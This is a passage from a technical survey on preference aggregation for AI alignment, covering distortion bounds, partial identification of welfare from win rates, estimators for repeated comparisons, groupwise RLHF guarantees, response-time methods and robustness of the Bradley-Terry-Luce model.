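Among rules of this kind, the Golden Rule's distortion grows most slowly as the number of options increases. But the harmonic rule has lower distortion with up to five options, so growth rates can be a poor guide when there are few options.

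### When utilities are linear in known features

Bounds that grow with the number of options are of little use for language models, which can give an enormous number of answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) gives bounds that depend on the number of features, d, instead. Utilities are weighted sums of known features, as in the earlier linear model, but each person has their own weights. Each option's features and each person's weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. People again rank the options without noise.

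Features limit the values the adversary can assign. Suppose option A has features (0.8, 0.2) and B has (0.2, 0.8). Anyone who ranks A first must put at least half their weight on the first feature, and nobody can value either option below 0.2 or above 0.8. If 60% rank A first and A is chosen, the worst-case average values are 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B. The distortion is therefore 1.63, compared with 2.33 in the earlier example. Adding copies of A or B doesn't give the adversary any more options.

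For their general bounds, Ge and colleagues also assume that every person's weights are a weighted average of the options' feature vectors. The table gives the order of the best distortion they establish.

| | Lottery | Single option |
|---|---|---|
| Rule knows the features | √d, which no rule can improve | At most d³, and at least d² for every rule |
| Rule sees only the rankings | At most d | No bound in terms of d |

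The d³ bound has a short proof. For each feature, the rule keeps the option that scores highest on it. From these d or fewer options, it picks the one that most often ranks first among them. Every person puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature. Since their weights are an average of the options' features, the option kept for that feature scores at least 1/d on it, so this person's favourite among the kept options is worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner is the favourite of at least 1/d of people, so its average utility is at least 1/d³, and no option's average utility can exceed 1.

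The √d rule mixes two lotteries equally. The first uses the features to guarantee an average utility of at least 1/d. The second draws a random committee of √d options and then picks a random member of it. It draws committees so that, for any option x, the expected share of people who prefer x to every member is at most 1/√d. For everyone else, some member is at least as good as x, so the members' average utilities sum to at least W(x) − 1/√d in expectation. A random member therefore has an expected average utility of at least W(x)/√d − 1/d. Averaging this with the 1/d from the first lottery gives at least W(x)/(2√d), so the distortion is at most 2√d.

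Ge and colleagues also compute the instance-optimal rule. Average utilities depend only on the population's average weights, and each ranking imposes linear inequalities on one person's weights. The algorithm starts with a few possible average weights and finds the best lottery against them. It then searches for average weights that fit the rankings and make this lottery do worse, adds them to the list, and repeats until it finds none. The same method works if people compare only some pairs.

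The researchers tested it on film ratings, with 100 people and 25 films in each run, and on 100 people's ratings of five statements about abortion. The instance-optimal rules had the lowest worst-case distortion, and their lead over the other rules tended to grow with the number of features. Worst-case distortion fell as the number of features rose, although the general lower bounds rise with it. This may be partly because the researchers fitted new features each time they changed the number, which also changed the utilities and rankings. When they measured distortion with the fitted utilities instead of the worst-case ones, even picking the option with the most first places did surprisingly well.

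### The range of welfare behind a 60% win rate

The same approach works for noisy comparisons. The worked calculation below, which is not a published result, uses the same two options as before, with β = 5, utilities between 0 and 1, and an observed win rate of exactly 60% for A.

Let g be a person's utility for A minus their utility for B, and let q = σ(5g) be the probability that they pick A. If we plot g against q, every possible person lies on the curve

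g = ln(q/(1 − q))/5,

which runs from g = −1 at q = 0.0067 to g = 1 at q = 0.9933. A population's win rate and average advantage for A are the averages of its members' q and g. The possible pairs of averages therefore fill the convex hull of the curve, which is the region a rubber band would enclose if stretched around it. The vertical slice through this region at q = 0.6 is the identified set.

The lower edge of the region is a straight line from the left end of the curve to the point where it touches the curve. At that point, the line and the curve have the same slope:

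(g + 1)/(σ(5g) − 0.0067) = 1/(5σ(5g)(1 − σ(5g))).

The solution is g = 0.352, where q = 0.853 and the slope is 1.597. Every person's g is at least −1 + 1.597(q − 0.0067), because the whole curve lies on or above this line. Averaging over people shows that no population with a 60% win rate can have an average advantage below

−1 + 1.597(0.6 − 0.0067) = −0.052.

The worst population described earlier, with about 70% of people at g = 0.352 and the rest at g = −1, reaches this bound. By symmetry, the upper edge is a line that starts at the right end of the curve and touches the curve again at g = −0.352. At q = 0.6, the line's height is 1 − 1.597(0.9933 − 0.6), or 0.372.

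The two edges are parallel, so the range shifts but keeps the same width, 0.424, as the win rate varies between 14.7% and 85.3%. The next table also gives the lottery with the smallest maximum regret.

| Win rate of A | Range for A's average advantage | Best probability of picking A | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.212 to 0.212 | 0.50 | 0.106 |
| 55% | −0.132 to 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.091 |
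| 60% | −0.052 to 0.372 | 0.88 | 0.046 |
| 65% | 0.027 to 0.452 | 1 | 0 |

Once A wins at least 63.3% of comparisons, it has the higher average utility in every population that fits.

With more than two options, finding the worst population is still a linear program, because win rates and average utilities are averages over people. The unknowns are the shares of people with each possible list of utilities. With m options, some worst population needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 different lists, one more than the number of win rates. But those lists aren't known in advance, and the shortcut for noiseless rankings doesn't apply because the worst lists can contain intermediate values like 0.352. Allowing only utilities in steps of 0.1 gives an approximation, with 1,331 possible lists for three options and about 26 billion for ten.

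### Three criteria, three lotteries

Suppose the system picks A with probability a. Its regret is 0.372(1 − a) at the upper end of the range and 0.052a at the lower end. These are equal at a = 0.372/0.424, or about 0.88, where both are about 0.046. Any other value of a makes one of them larger.

In the worst population for maximin welfare, everyone values A at 0.081 and B at 0, which also produces a 60% win rate. The lottery then yields welfare of 0.081a, which is largest when a = 1, so maximin always picks A.

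Two populations determine the lottery's smallest possible worst-case ratio. In the one just described, the best option's average utility is 1/a times the lottery's. In the other, 72.6% of people value A at 0.309 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 1. B's average utility is then 1.22 times A's, the largest ratio in B's favour that fits the data. The lottery's worst-case ratio is smallest at a = 0.85, where the ratio of the best option's average utility to the lottery's is the same in both populations.

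| Criterion | Probability of picking A | Lowest average utility | Maximum regret | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin welfare | 1 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 1.22 |
| Minimax regret | 0.88 | 0.071 | 0.046 | 1.19 |
| Minimum ratio | 0.85 | 0.069 | 0.057 | 1.18 |
| None (coin toss) | 0.50 | 0.041 | 0.186 | 2.00 |

The three criteria nearly agree here, but the choice between them matters more when the vote is closer. At a win rate just above 50%, maximin still always picks A, while minimax regret picks it only about half the time. The minimum ratio picks it about 62% of the time, because it guards against a population in which everyone values B at 0 and A at slightly more than 0. Never picking A would then lose all the achievable welfare, however small that is.

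### Sampling error and missing information together

These calculations treat the win rate as known. Econometricians have studied a harder problem, in which a planner has a finite sample and must choose between two policies when even unlimited data wouldn't show which is better. In *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, Yata (2023) derives a rule that minimises the worst expected regret. The theorem requires normally distributed data with known variance and a convex set of possible parameters that is symmetric around zero.

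The 60% example approximately fits these conditions. The possible pairs (win rate minus 1/2, average advantage) form a convex region, and swapping the names of A and B reverses the signs of both values. With n comparisons, the observed win rate is roughly normal, with a standard error s of about 0.5/√n when the true rate is near 50%.

Yata's proof uses the modulus of continuity, which here is the largest average advantage possible when the win rate is within ε of 50%. It equals 0.212 + 1.597ε. An adversary who increases ε raises the possible loss but also makes the better option easier to detect. The expected regret is therefore the product

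(0.212 + 1.597ε) × Φ(−ε/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(−ε/s) is the probability that the observed majority favours the wrong option.

With up to 22 comparisons, the product is largest at some positive ε, and the optimal rule picks whichever option won more often. With more than 22, it is largest at ε = 0, where the answers contain no information about which option is better. Always picking the majority winner is then no longer optimal, because if A's win rate were slightly above 50%, this rule would almost always pick A in a large sample, even if B were better by 0.21. Yata's rule instead adds random noise to the observed win rate, enough to raise its standard error to 0.106, and picks whichever option is then ahead. For any number of comparisons above 22, the worst expected regret is 0.106.

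But this criterion doesn't determine what to do at every win rate. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that when the identified set is large enough, infinitely many rules minimise the worst expected regret, and all of them sometimes randomise. In the example with unlimited data, any probability of picking A between 0.71 and 1 at a 60% win rate keeps the regret below 0.106. Among these optimal rules, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye choose the one that randomises for the fewest of the possible samples, because policymakers may find it hard to justify a random choice.

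They also prove that maximin welfare, applied before the data arrive, keeps the status quo whatever the data. In the two-option example, it can't rank the rules, because everyone might value both options at 0, so every rule guarantees exactly 0. Maximin favoured A above only because that calculation took the 60% win rate as given.

Opocher reviews methods that start from the observed sample. One uses a confidence set, as pessimism does, and gives a bound on regret that holds with a stated probability. Another, by Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, finds the worst case at each possible value of the quantity the data can identify, which here is the win rate. It then averages these worst cases over the values that are plausible given the sample. The table applies both ideas to an observed win rate of 60%, using regret and allowing lotteries, and compares them with Yata's rule.

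| Probability of picking A | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret over a 95% confidence interval | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Smallest average of the worst-case regrets | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Yata's rule | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With 100 comparisons, the first method hedges most because its interval includes true win rates as low as 50.4%. The second method gives such low win rates little weight and picks A outright. The first method's maximum regret over its interval falls from 0.148 with 100 comparisons to 0.058 with 10,000. As the sample grows, the first two methods converge on the 0.88 from the earlier calculation because the estimate of the win rate becomes more precise. Yata's rule doesn't, because it minimises the largest regret over all win rates, and regret is largest at a win rate of 50%.

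## What extra information reduces the loss?

With β = 5 and a 60% win rate for A, A's average advantage can lie anywhere from −0.052 to 0.372, and single answers from new people will never narrow that range. The system could narrow it by asking each person the same question several times, finding out which groups they belong to, asking them a second question or a three-way question, or recording how long they take to answer.

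### Why averaging repeated answers can fail

In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao let each person compare the same two options r times. The aim is to rank options by average utility when the smallest gap between any two averages is Δ. (On a leaderboard, a "person" is again a user together with a task.)

The obvious method computes each person's MLE from their r answers, caps it between −1 and 1 because utility gaps can't be larger, and averages over people. The cap introduces a bias, because someone who prefers A by 1 can get an estimate below 1 but never above it. At β = 1 with 100 answers, the average estimate for such a person is nearly 0.09 too low. This bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√r, so it is still about 0.009 with 10,000 answers. For gaps well inside the range, the bias is much smaller, of order 1/r.

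The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose 35% of people prefer A by 1 and 65% prefer B by 0.5, so that A's average advantage is 0.025. With 100 answers from each person, the estimates of this advantage average about −0.008, and recruiting more people only makes the system more likely to rank B above A. The average estimate becomes positive at about 170 answers per person. If the shares are 33.5% and 66.5%, the true advantage is 0.0025, and the estimate becomes positive at about 15,000 answers per person. Aiyer and Shao use populations like these to prove that the method needs on the order of 1/Δ² answers per person.

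### The harmonic correction

A better method starts from a series for the log-odds. If p is the probability that a person picks A, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = the sum over k = 1, 2, 3, ... of (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k,

and dividing by β gives the person's utility gap. The term p^k is the probability that A wins k times in a row. With r answers, the system can estimate it without bias for every k up to r, as the share of all sets of k answers in which A won every time. Substituting these estimates into the first r terms gives a simple formula. If A won w of the r answers, the estimated gap is

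(H_w − H_(r−w))/β,

where H_w = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/w is a harmonic number and H_0 = 0. (One line in the paper's appendix has H_r in place of H_w.)

At β = 1, three wins out of four give an estimate of 0.83, compared with 1.10 for the MLE without a cap. Four wins out of four give 2.08, whereas the uncapped MLE is infinite. Some estimates therefore lie outside the possible range, but allowing this removes the bias that the cap created.

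The expected estimate is exactly the first r terms of the series, so the only bias comes from the terms left out. These add up to at most

2σ(β)^(r+1)/(β(r + 1)(1 − σ(β))),

which shrinks geometrically in r. On the order of log(1/Δ) answers per person are therefore enough, with a number of people proportional to 1/Δ².

The first few repetitions don't necessarily help. In the population where 70% prefer A by 0.35 and 30% prefer B by 1, with β = 5, A's true average advantage is −0.055. The expected estimate is 0.039 with one answer per person, 0.073 with five and 0.063 with ten. It first drops below zero at 44 answers per person and reaches −0.031 at 100. The people with the strongest preferences cause the delay, because σ(5) is 0.993 and its powers shrink slowly.

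### What r answers can't reveal

If a person picks A with probability p, a given sequence of r answers with w wins for A has probability p^w(1 − p)^(r−w). This is a polynomial in p of degree r, so the data depend on the population only through the averages of p, p², …, p^r. The log-odds are not a polynomial in p, so two populations can agree on all those averages and still differ in average utility.

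When β = 5 and A's win rate is 50%, a second answer from each person doesn't reduce the worst case. In one possible population, 42% of people prefer A by 1 and 58% prefer B by 0.352. A second population is its mirror image, with A and B swapped. In both, a person picks A twice with probability 42.4%, B twice with probability 42.4%, and each option once otherwise. Yet A is ahead by 0.212 on average in the first population and behind by 0.212 in the second, which is the same range that one answer per person leaves. A third answer separates these two populations, since A wins all three in 41.1% of cases in the first and 36.2% in the second.

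For general r, the largest average advantage that can stay hidden in this way is at least the error of the best degree-r polynomial approximation to the utility gap as a function of p. Aiyer and Shao show that this error is at least of order tanh(β/4)^r/r, so every method needs at least order log(1/Δ) answers per person, which matches the harmonic correction.

The match holds for a fixed β. The next table evaluates both bounds with their constants.

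| Smallest gap Δ | β = 1: any method, at least | β = 1: harmonic proof | β = 5: any method, at least | β = 5: harmonic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 28 | 9 | 1,605 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 36 | 17 | 1,948 |

Making the gap ten times smaller adds relatively few answers. Raising β from 1 to 5 multiplies the number of answers in the harmonic proof by more than 50, because that number grows roughly like e^β.

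### Stopping at random

Most people don't need to answer that often. Russian roulette, a technique that dates back to von Neumann and Ulam, estimates a long series by computing a random number of its terms. The system draws a number K for each person, asks K questions, and uses only the first K terms of the series. It divides the kth term by the probability that K is at least k. Later terms appear rarely but get more weight, so the expected estimate is the same as for the harmonic correction.

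Aiyer and Shao set the probability that K is at least k to ρ^(k−1)/k, for k up to a maximum of r and some ρ between σ(β) and 1. Their experiments use the ρ halfway between those limits. The average number of answers is then at most 2.3 at β = 1 and 5.7 at β = 5, however small Δ is. But at β = 5, about 0.7% of people would still have to answer the same question 100 times or more.

The maximum r depends on Δ, which may be unknown in advance. A version without a maximum avoids this dependence and still needs a constant number of answers on average, but with the same ρ, that number is about 7 at β = 1 and 299 at β = 5.

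### Experiments with repeated answers

The experiments set β = 1 and rank five language models. In the synthetic population, about a third of people prefer one model to another by 1, the rest prefer the other by 0.49, and the average gap between these two models is Δ. The table gives the smallest tested number of answers per person at which each method ranks all five models correctly with unlimited people. The calibrated MLE replaces each possible capped estimate with a value from a lookup table. A linear program chooses these values to keep the bias small.

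| Smallest gap Δ | Average of capped MLEs | Calibrated MLE | Harmonic correction | Random stopping, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 1,024 | 12 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.005 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 2.2 |

When at least 30% of people instead had the average preference between those two models, one answer per person was enough at Δ = 0.015, even for the average of capped MLEs.

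For a more realistic test, Aiyer and Shao sorted prompts from a dataset of 140,000 Arena votes into 30 clusters and fitted BTL scores within each. They rescaled the scores of five models so that average utilities differed by 0.005. With the actual mix of prompts, one answer per person was enough to rank the models correctly. They then reweighted the clusters by up to a factor of five to make the capped method fail, without changing any model's average utility. On this mix, the average of capped MLEs needed 96 answers per person, the harmonic correction needed 4, and random stopping used 1.8 on average.

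Recovering the correct ranking also takes many people. On the adversarial mix with r = 32, the harmonic correction recovered the full ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 people and in 99.95% with a million. Random stopping recovered it in 9% of simulations with 100,000 people and in 64% with a million. The two methods are closer when compared by total answers, because random stopping with a million people uses about 2.3 million answers, while the harmonic correction with 100,000 people uses 3.2 million.

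Such data are hard to collect. In January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also assumes that repeated answers are independent once the person's utilities are fixed. Someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, and the estimator would overstate the strength of their preference.

### One policy for many overlapping groups

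A chatbot with user accounts often has information about the person it is answering, and it can give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth use this information while still asking each person only one question. The designer names K groups in advance, and the system compares its policy's average utility in each group with that of the best single policy for that group.

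If the groups don't overlap, the system can compute a separate maximal lottery for each. But a parent over 60 may belong to both the group of parents and the group of people over 60, and can receive only one policy. With K original groups, treating every combination of memberships as its own group would split the data among up to 2^K groups, or 1,024 when K is 10.

Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps one policy and one weight for each group. In each round, it does the following:

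- It mixes the policies of all the groups that the current person belongs to, according to the groups' weights and learning rates.
- The person compares two options. In the adaptive version, one comes from this mixture and the other is a random alternative.
- The winner gains credit in proportion to the loser's probability under the mixture, and the loser loses credit in proportion to the winner's. GLHF corrects these credits for how likely the pair was to appear.
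- Each of the person's groups shifts its policy towards options with positive credit, within the KL limit. A group's weight rises if its policy earned positive credit on average, and falls if the credit was negative.

The mixture's average credit is zero because the winner's gain and the loser's loss cancel, so increases in some groups' weights offset decreases in others. If one group's policy kept beating the mixture, its weight would keep growing until the mixture followed it. GLHF returns the average of the mixtures from all rounds.

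The result is that, within every group, no fixed policy allowed by the KL limit wins much more than half of its comparisons with GLHF's policy. Averaging the linearization lemma over one group instead of the whole population then gives the optimal distortion factor for that group. With T comparisons, a group that makes up a share p of the population gets at least its best average utility divided by the distortion factor, minus 2ε/β, where

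ε = 8√(RH/(Tp)) + 8RH/(Tp).

For m options, R is m − 1 with adaptive pairs and m(m − 1)/2 with random pairs. H is the KL limit plus terms that grow like log K and log(1/δ), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails for some group. The next table gives the error term 2ε/β for four options, a million comparisons, β = 5, 95% confidence and no effective KL limit.

| Group's share of people | 10 groups | 1,000 groups | 10 groups, random pairs |
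|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

Adding groups costs little, but small groups need many more comparisons. For a fixed error, the required T is proportional to 1/p.

### When group members agree

Knowing which groups someone belongs to doesn't improve the worst-case factor, because membership may be unrelated to preferences. Each group could then contain the same mixture of people as the coin-flip population in the lower bound.

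Informative groups allow a better bound on the loss, because the earlier bound for people who nearly agree on a favourite holds within each group, and different groups can agree on different favourites. With unlimited data, GLHF loses at most G × (distortion factor − 1), where G now compares the members' own favourites with the best allowed policy for their group.

Suppose half of all users value A at 0.9 and B at 0.3, and the other half value A at 0.3 and B at 0.9. Any one policy applied to everyone has an average utility of 0.6. If the system can tell the halves apart and no KL limit applies, G is zero in both groups. With enough data, GLHF then gives each half its favourite, for an average utility of 0.9. Its distortion over the whole population is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, which is below 1 because the benchmark is a single policy for everyone.

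A KL limit can make G positive even in a group that fully agrees. If the reference policy rarely gives the group's favourite, the best allowed policy may yield 0.85 instead of 0.9. At β = 5, the bound then allows a further loss of 1.53 × 0.05, or about 0.08.

### Coffee ratings and synthetic ratings

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on the coffee ratings and synthetic ratings from the earlier simulations. They used rescaled ratings as utilities, simulated one comparison per person, and measured welfare on people whose comparisons the system had not used. The six overlapping groups in the coffee study were everyone and five subgroups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children, and working from home. In the main experiment, people always picked the coffee they had rated higher, and policies had to stay within a KL divergence of 0.5 from a uniform choice.

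The synthetic ratings come from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" while playing personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The researchers combined separately drawn ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents. The table gives each method's distortion in the group it serves worst, averaged over repeated splits of the data.

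| Method | Coffee | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Uniform choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, the advantage over NLHF was 0.20 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.25), and the advantage over a uniform choice was much smaller. Training one policy for everyone raised average welfare but lowered it in several subgroups, so the worst-served group would have been better off with no training. A uniform choice did badly in the synthetic study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

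The theory gives no guarantee for these noiseless answers, but using groups helped about as much at β = 4, where GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the synthetic ratings. The sample is still too small for the theory to explain those results, because with about 3,000 comparisons the error term would be about 0.42 for the group containing everyone and larger for the other groups.

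Choosing pairs adaptively had a smaller effect than using groups. It lowered worst-group distortion from 1.091 to 1.080 for coffee and from 1.099 to 1.070 for the synthetic ratings. In the synthetic study, 674 adaptive comparisons did about as well as the full set of roughly 1,350 random ones.

The choice of groups may have favoured GLHF. The researchers set aside about a tenth of the respondents to choose groups, and they included some groups whose preferences differed from the average. For coffee, they chose the groups by judgment and had already seen the data.

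### Two questions per person

Using repeated answers requires no assumption about how a person's utilities for different options are related. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes much more and needs fewer answers. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of d known features, that each person's weight vector has length 1, and that the system can find a pair of options whose feature difference points in any given direction. Its main results also assume that people answer without noise.

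Under these assumptions, one comparison per person identifies the average weights, and so the option with the highest average utility. The system asks each person about a random direction q and records q if the person prefers the option with more of it, and zero otherwise. For someone with weights θ, the average recorded vector points in the direction of θ because the random directions are symmetric around θ. Its length c is the same for everyone (1/π with two features), so averaging over people gives c times the population's average weights.

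This is consistent with the earlier lower bound, in which one comparison per person leaves average utilities undetermined. That construction needs a majority that barely cares about any of the options, which the fixed length of the weights rules out. Here, someone can be nearly indifferent about a question only because its feature difference is almost perpendicular to their weights, and a slightly different question would reverse their answer. The system learns the strength of preferences from how answers change between questions. The symmetry argument also works with BTL noise if everyone has the same β and all feature differences have the same length.

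One comparison per person still can't show how much people disagree. Suppose half the population has weights close to (1, 0) and half close to (−1, 0). Every question then splits people evenly. The same happens if the two halves have weights close to (0, 1) and (0, −1). If each person instead answers both (1, 1) and (1, −1), almost everyone in the first population gives the same answer to both, while almost everyone in the second gives opposite answers.

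Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. One answer per person determines the average of every polynomial in the weights that has only odd-degree terms. Any product of an even number of weights can be split into two factors of odd degree, and the joint answers to two questions determine the average of that product. A system could then choose options by criteria other than average utility, such as average utility minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which penalises inequality, or the average logarithm of utility. The number of people needed to estimate any given moment of the distribution grows polynomially with the number of features and the desired precision.

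A single question can also be enough if people report how strongly they feel. If each person says whether their utility gap exceeds a fixed threshold, the answers identify the whole distribution for almost every threshold. This requires the system to control the length of the feature difference as well as its direction.

### Best-of-three questions

Another option is to show three alternatives and ask for the best. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, under certain structural conditions, best-of-three choices make a model with hidden utilities essentially fully identifiable, while pairwise choices don't.

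Choices among three options can provide information that pairwise comparisons don't, as the coin-flip population from the lower bound shows. In the earlier example with β = 5, a 19.9% minority cares only about option a, and pairwise data from new people can't reveal that a is best. If people instead choose among a and two other options according to Luce's formula, the minority picks a 98.7% of the time and the majority picks it 23.3% of the time, so a wins 38.3% of the time overall. Among three ordinary options, each would win 33.3% of the time. Adding a third option spreads the nearly indifferent majority's choices across more options but barely changes how often the minority picks a.

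### Response times

People tend to answer faster when they prefer one option more strongly. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this tendency to estimate average utility from one answer per person. They use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of choice in psychology. In this model, a person's evidence about A and B fluctuates randomly while drifting at a rate equal to the utility gap v. The person picks A when the evidence reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b.

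The probability of picking A is then σ(2bv), which is the BTL model with β = 2b. At β = 5, the average response time is 6.25 units for someone who is indifferent, 5.03 for a gap of 0.35 and 2.47 for a gap of 1. In the 70/30 population, the minority that strongly prefers B therefore answers about twice as fast as the majority.

The estimator counts each answer for A as positive and each answer for B as negative, then multiplies each by a weight that depends on its response time. At β = 5, the weight is 2.10 for an answer that takes 1 unit of time, 0.60 for 2.5 units, 0.13 for 5 and 0.007 for 10. Echenique and colleagues derive the only smooth weighting for which the expected result equals the utility gap for every possible v. The average over people is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average utility gap, however people differ.

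The weights depend on b, the distance to the boundary, which the system can estimate from the fastest responses. Evidence that reaches the boundary very quickly does so mostly by chance, so the frequency of very fast answers depends on b and hardly at all on v. The system cannot separate b from the size of the utility gaps using choices alone. The estimate of b converges slowly, but the average utility gap computed with it still approaches the true value as the number of people grows.

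With many options, the method assumes that utilities are linear in known features and fits the weighted answers by ordinary least squares. People's feature weights may differ in any way within a bounded range. With unlimited data, the method finds the option with the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1, whereas no method that uses only choices can guarantee a distortion below 2.53 at β = 5 with many options.

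In simulations, the response-time estimate's error kept falling as the sample grew, while the error of a single BTL model levelled off at a fixed bias even when the model was given the true b. Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller reward today and a reward of 10 after a delay of up to a year. The target was the average of the money and delay weights from BTL models fitted to each person separately. From 5,000 anonymous decisions, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a BTL model fitted to choices alone. These correspond to angles of about 4 and 6.5 degrees, so both estimates were close to the target.

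The main result requires everyone to have the same boundary, as the distortion results require a shared β. It also treats the recorded time as time spent deciding, but people comparing chatbot answers may spend much of that time reading. Standard preference datasets also don't record response times.

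## What survives if the Bradley-Terry-Luce model is wrong?

Some of the guarantees in earlier sections need only win rates, while others depend on the exact shape of σ.

| Guarantee | What it assumes about the answers |
|---|---|
| The maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with any option | Fixed win rates |
| The maximal lottery never picks an option that everyone values less than some other option | The more a person values an option, the more often they pick it |
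| Distortion bounds for the maximal lottery, NLHF, Borda and Copeland | One curve links everyone's utility gaps to their choices, and utilities are comparable |
| Error rates for fitted scores, and most regret bounds | The BTL curve, and one set of utilities for everyone |

The maximal lottery's win-rate guarantee follows from the minimax theorem, so it holds for any table of win rates, whether or not the Bradley-Terry-Luce model produced them. The comparison guarantee in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* also holds without the model, because it allows a person's answers to depend on their utilities and circumstances in any way, and the algorithm never uses β. The people who answer must still be a random sample of the people the system serves.

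The second guarantee needs a slightly stronger assumption, that each person picks an option more often the more they value it. Suppose everyone values y above x. Then y has a higher win rate than x against every option. If a lottery gives x some probability, moving that probability to y produces a lottery that beats the original, so the original isn't maximal. People may differ in how reliably they answer, and the argument doesn't require comparing utilities between people.

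Neither guarantee limits how much average utility the lottery loses. For that, we need a link between utilities and choices.

### Other links between utility and choice

Let F(d) be the probability that a person picks an option they value d more than the alternative. The distortion proof by Gölz and colleagues uses only three properties of the BTL curve: it rises, it is symmetric (F(d) + F(−d) = 1), and it is concave for positive d. For any link with these properties, the linearization lemma holds with the slopes of that link's own tangent at zero and chord from 0 to 1, and the distortion factor is their ratio,

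F′(0)/(F(1) − 1/2).

The lower bound also carries over. In the coin-flip population, where h is the majority's small utility for the ordinary options, the minority's option is better by a factor of (F(h) − 1/2)/(h(F(1) − 1/2)). As h shrinks, this factor approaches the same expression. Alipour and Goyal's bounds on Borda and Copeland rely on the same properties of σ, so those rules still have at most twice the distortion factor.

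If the random errors in perceived utility follow a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution, the link is the probit link, F(d) = Φ(βd). Its slope at zero is β/√(2π), so for large β the factor grows like 0.8β, compared with 0.5β for BTL. But at the same β, answers are more reliable under the probit link, so the next table compares the links at equal reliability, measured by how often people pick an option worth 1 over an option worth 0.

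| Best option beats worst | BTL | Probit | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 99% | 2.34 | 1.89 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 3.46 | 2.47 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 4.61 | 2.97 | 1 |

With a linear link, the tangent and the chord coincide, so the factor is 1. The probit link does better than BTL here because the BTL curve is steeper near zero when both pass through the same point at d = 1.

Reliability at the extremes therefore doesn't determine the factor. If people picked the better option 99% of the time, however small the difference in value, F would jump at zero and the distortion would be unbounded.

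Concavity also matters. Suppose people choose between two options by coin toss whenever the utility gap is below 0.1. If everyone values one option at 0.09 and the rest at 0, no method can find the good option from their answers. The distortion then grows with the number of options, but the loss in average utility is at most 0.09.

Careless clicks, meaning answers unrelated to preferences, only increase the amount of data the system needs. They shrink the slopes of the tangent and the chord by the same proportion, so the factor stays the same.

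### When β is unknown or differs between people

A system can run maximal lotteries and NLHF without knowing β, and an upper limit on β is enough to state their distortion guarantee.

Methods that convert win rates into utilities rely more on the model being correct. In the two-option example, a 60% win rate for A is consistent with very different average advantages, depending on β.

| β | Range for A's average advantage |
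|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| 5 | −0.05 to 0.37 |
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.46 |
| No noise | −0.40 to 0.60 |

A is certainly better if β is below about 4, but B may be better if β is higher. Gölz and colleagues cite a related result from 2023, in which Wang, Liu and Jin show that the best policy cannot be determined when the choice model is unknown.

When everyone shares the same utilities u, the scores fitted in RLHF estimate βu. If training uses a KL penalty, doubling β therefore has the same effect on the policy as halving the penalty's weight. A developer who tunes that weight by trial and error partly compensates for not knowing β.

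The factor is larger if β differs between people in a way that is related to what they want. Suppose each person's β lies between 1 and 5. The tangent must now be steep enough for the most reliable people (β = 5), and the chord must be shallow enough for the least reliable (β = 1). The factor becomes (5/4)/(σ(1) − 1/2), or 5.41, compared with 2.53 when everyone has β = 5.

In the coin-flip construction, a minority of 34.6% values option a at 1 and every other option at 0, but answers carelessly, with β = 1. The majority values a at 0 and every other option at 0.1, and answers carefully, with β = 5. Across the whole population, every comparison is a fair coin flip, yet a has 5.3 times the average utility of any other option. If some people's β could be arbitrarily close to zero, the distortion would have no bound.

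If β is unrelated to preferences, the loss is much smaller. When half the population has β = 1 and half has β = 5, we can average the two curves into a single link, which is still symmetric and concave for positive gaps. The factor is then 0.75/0.362 = 2.07, below the 2.53 when everyone has β = 5.

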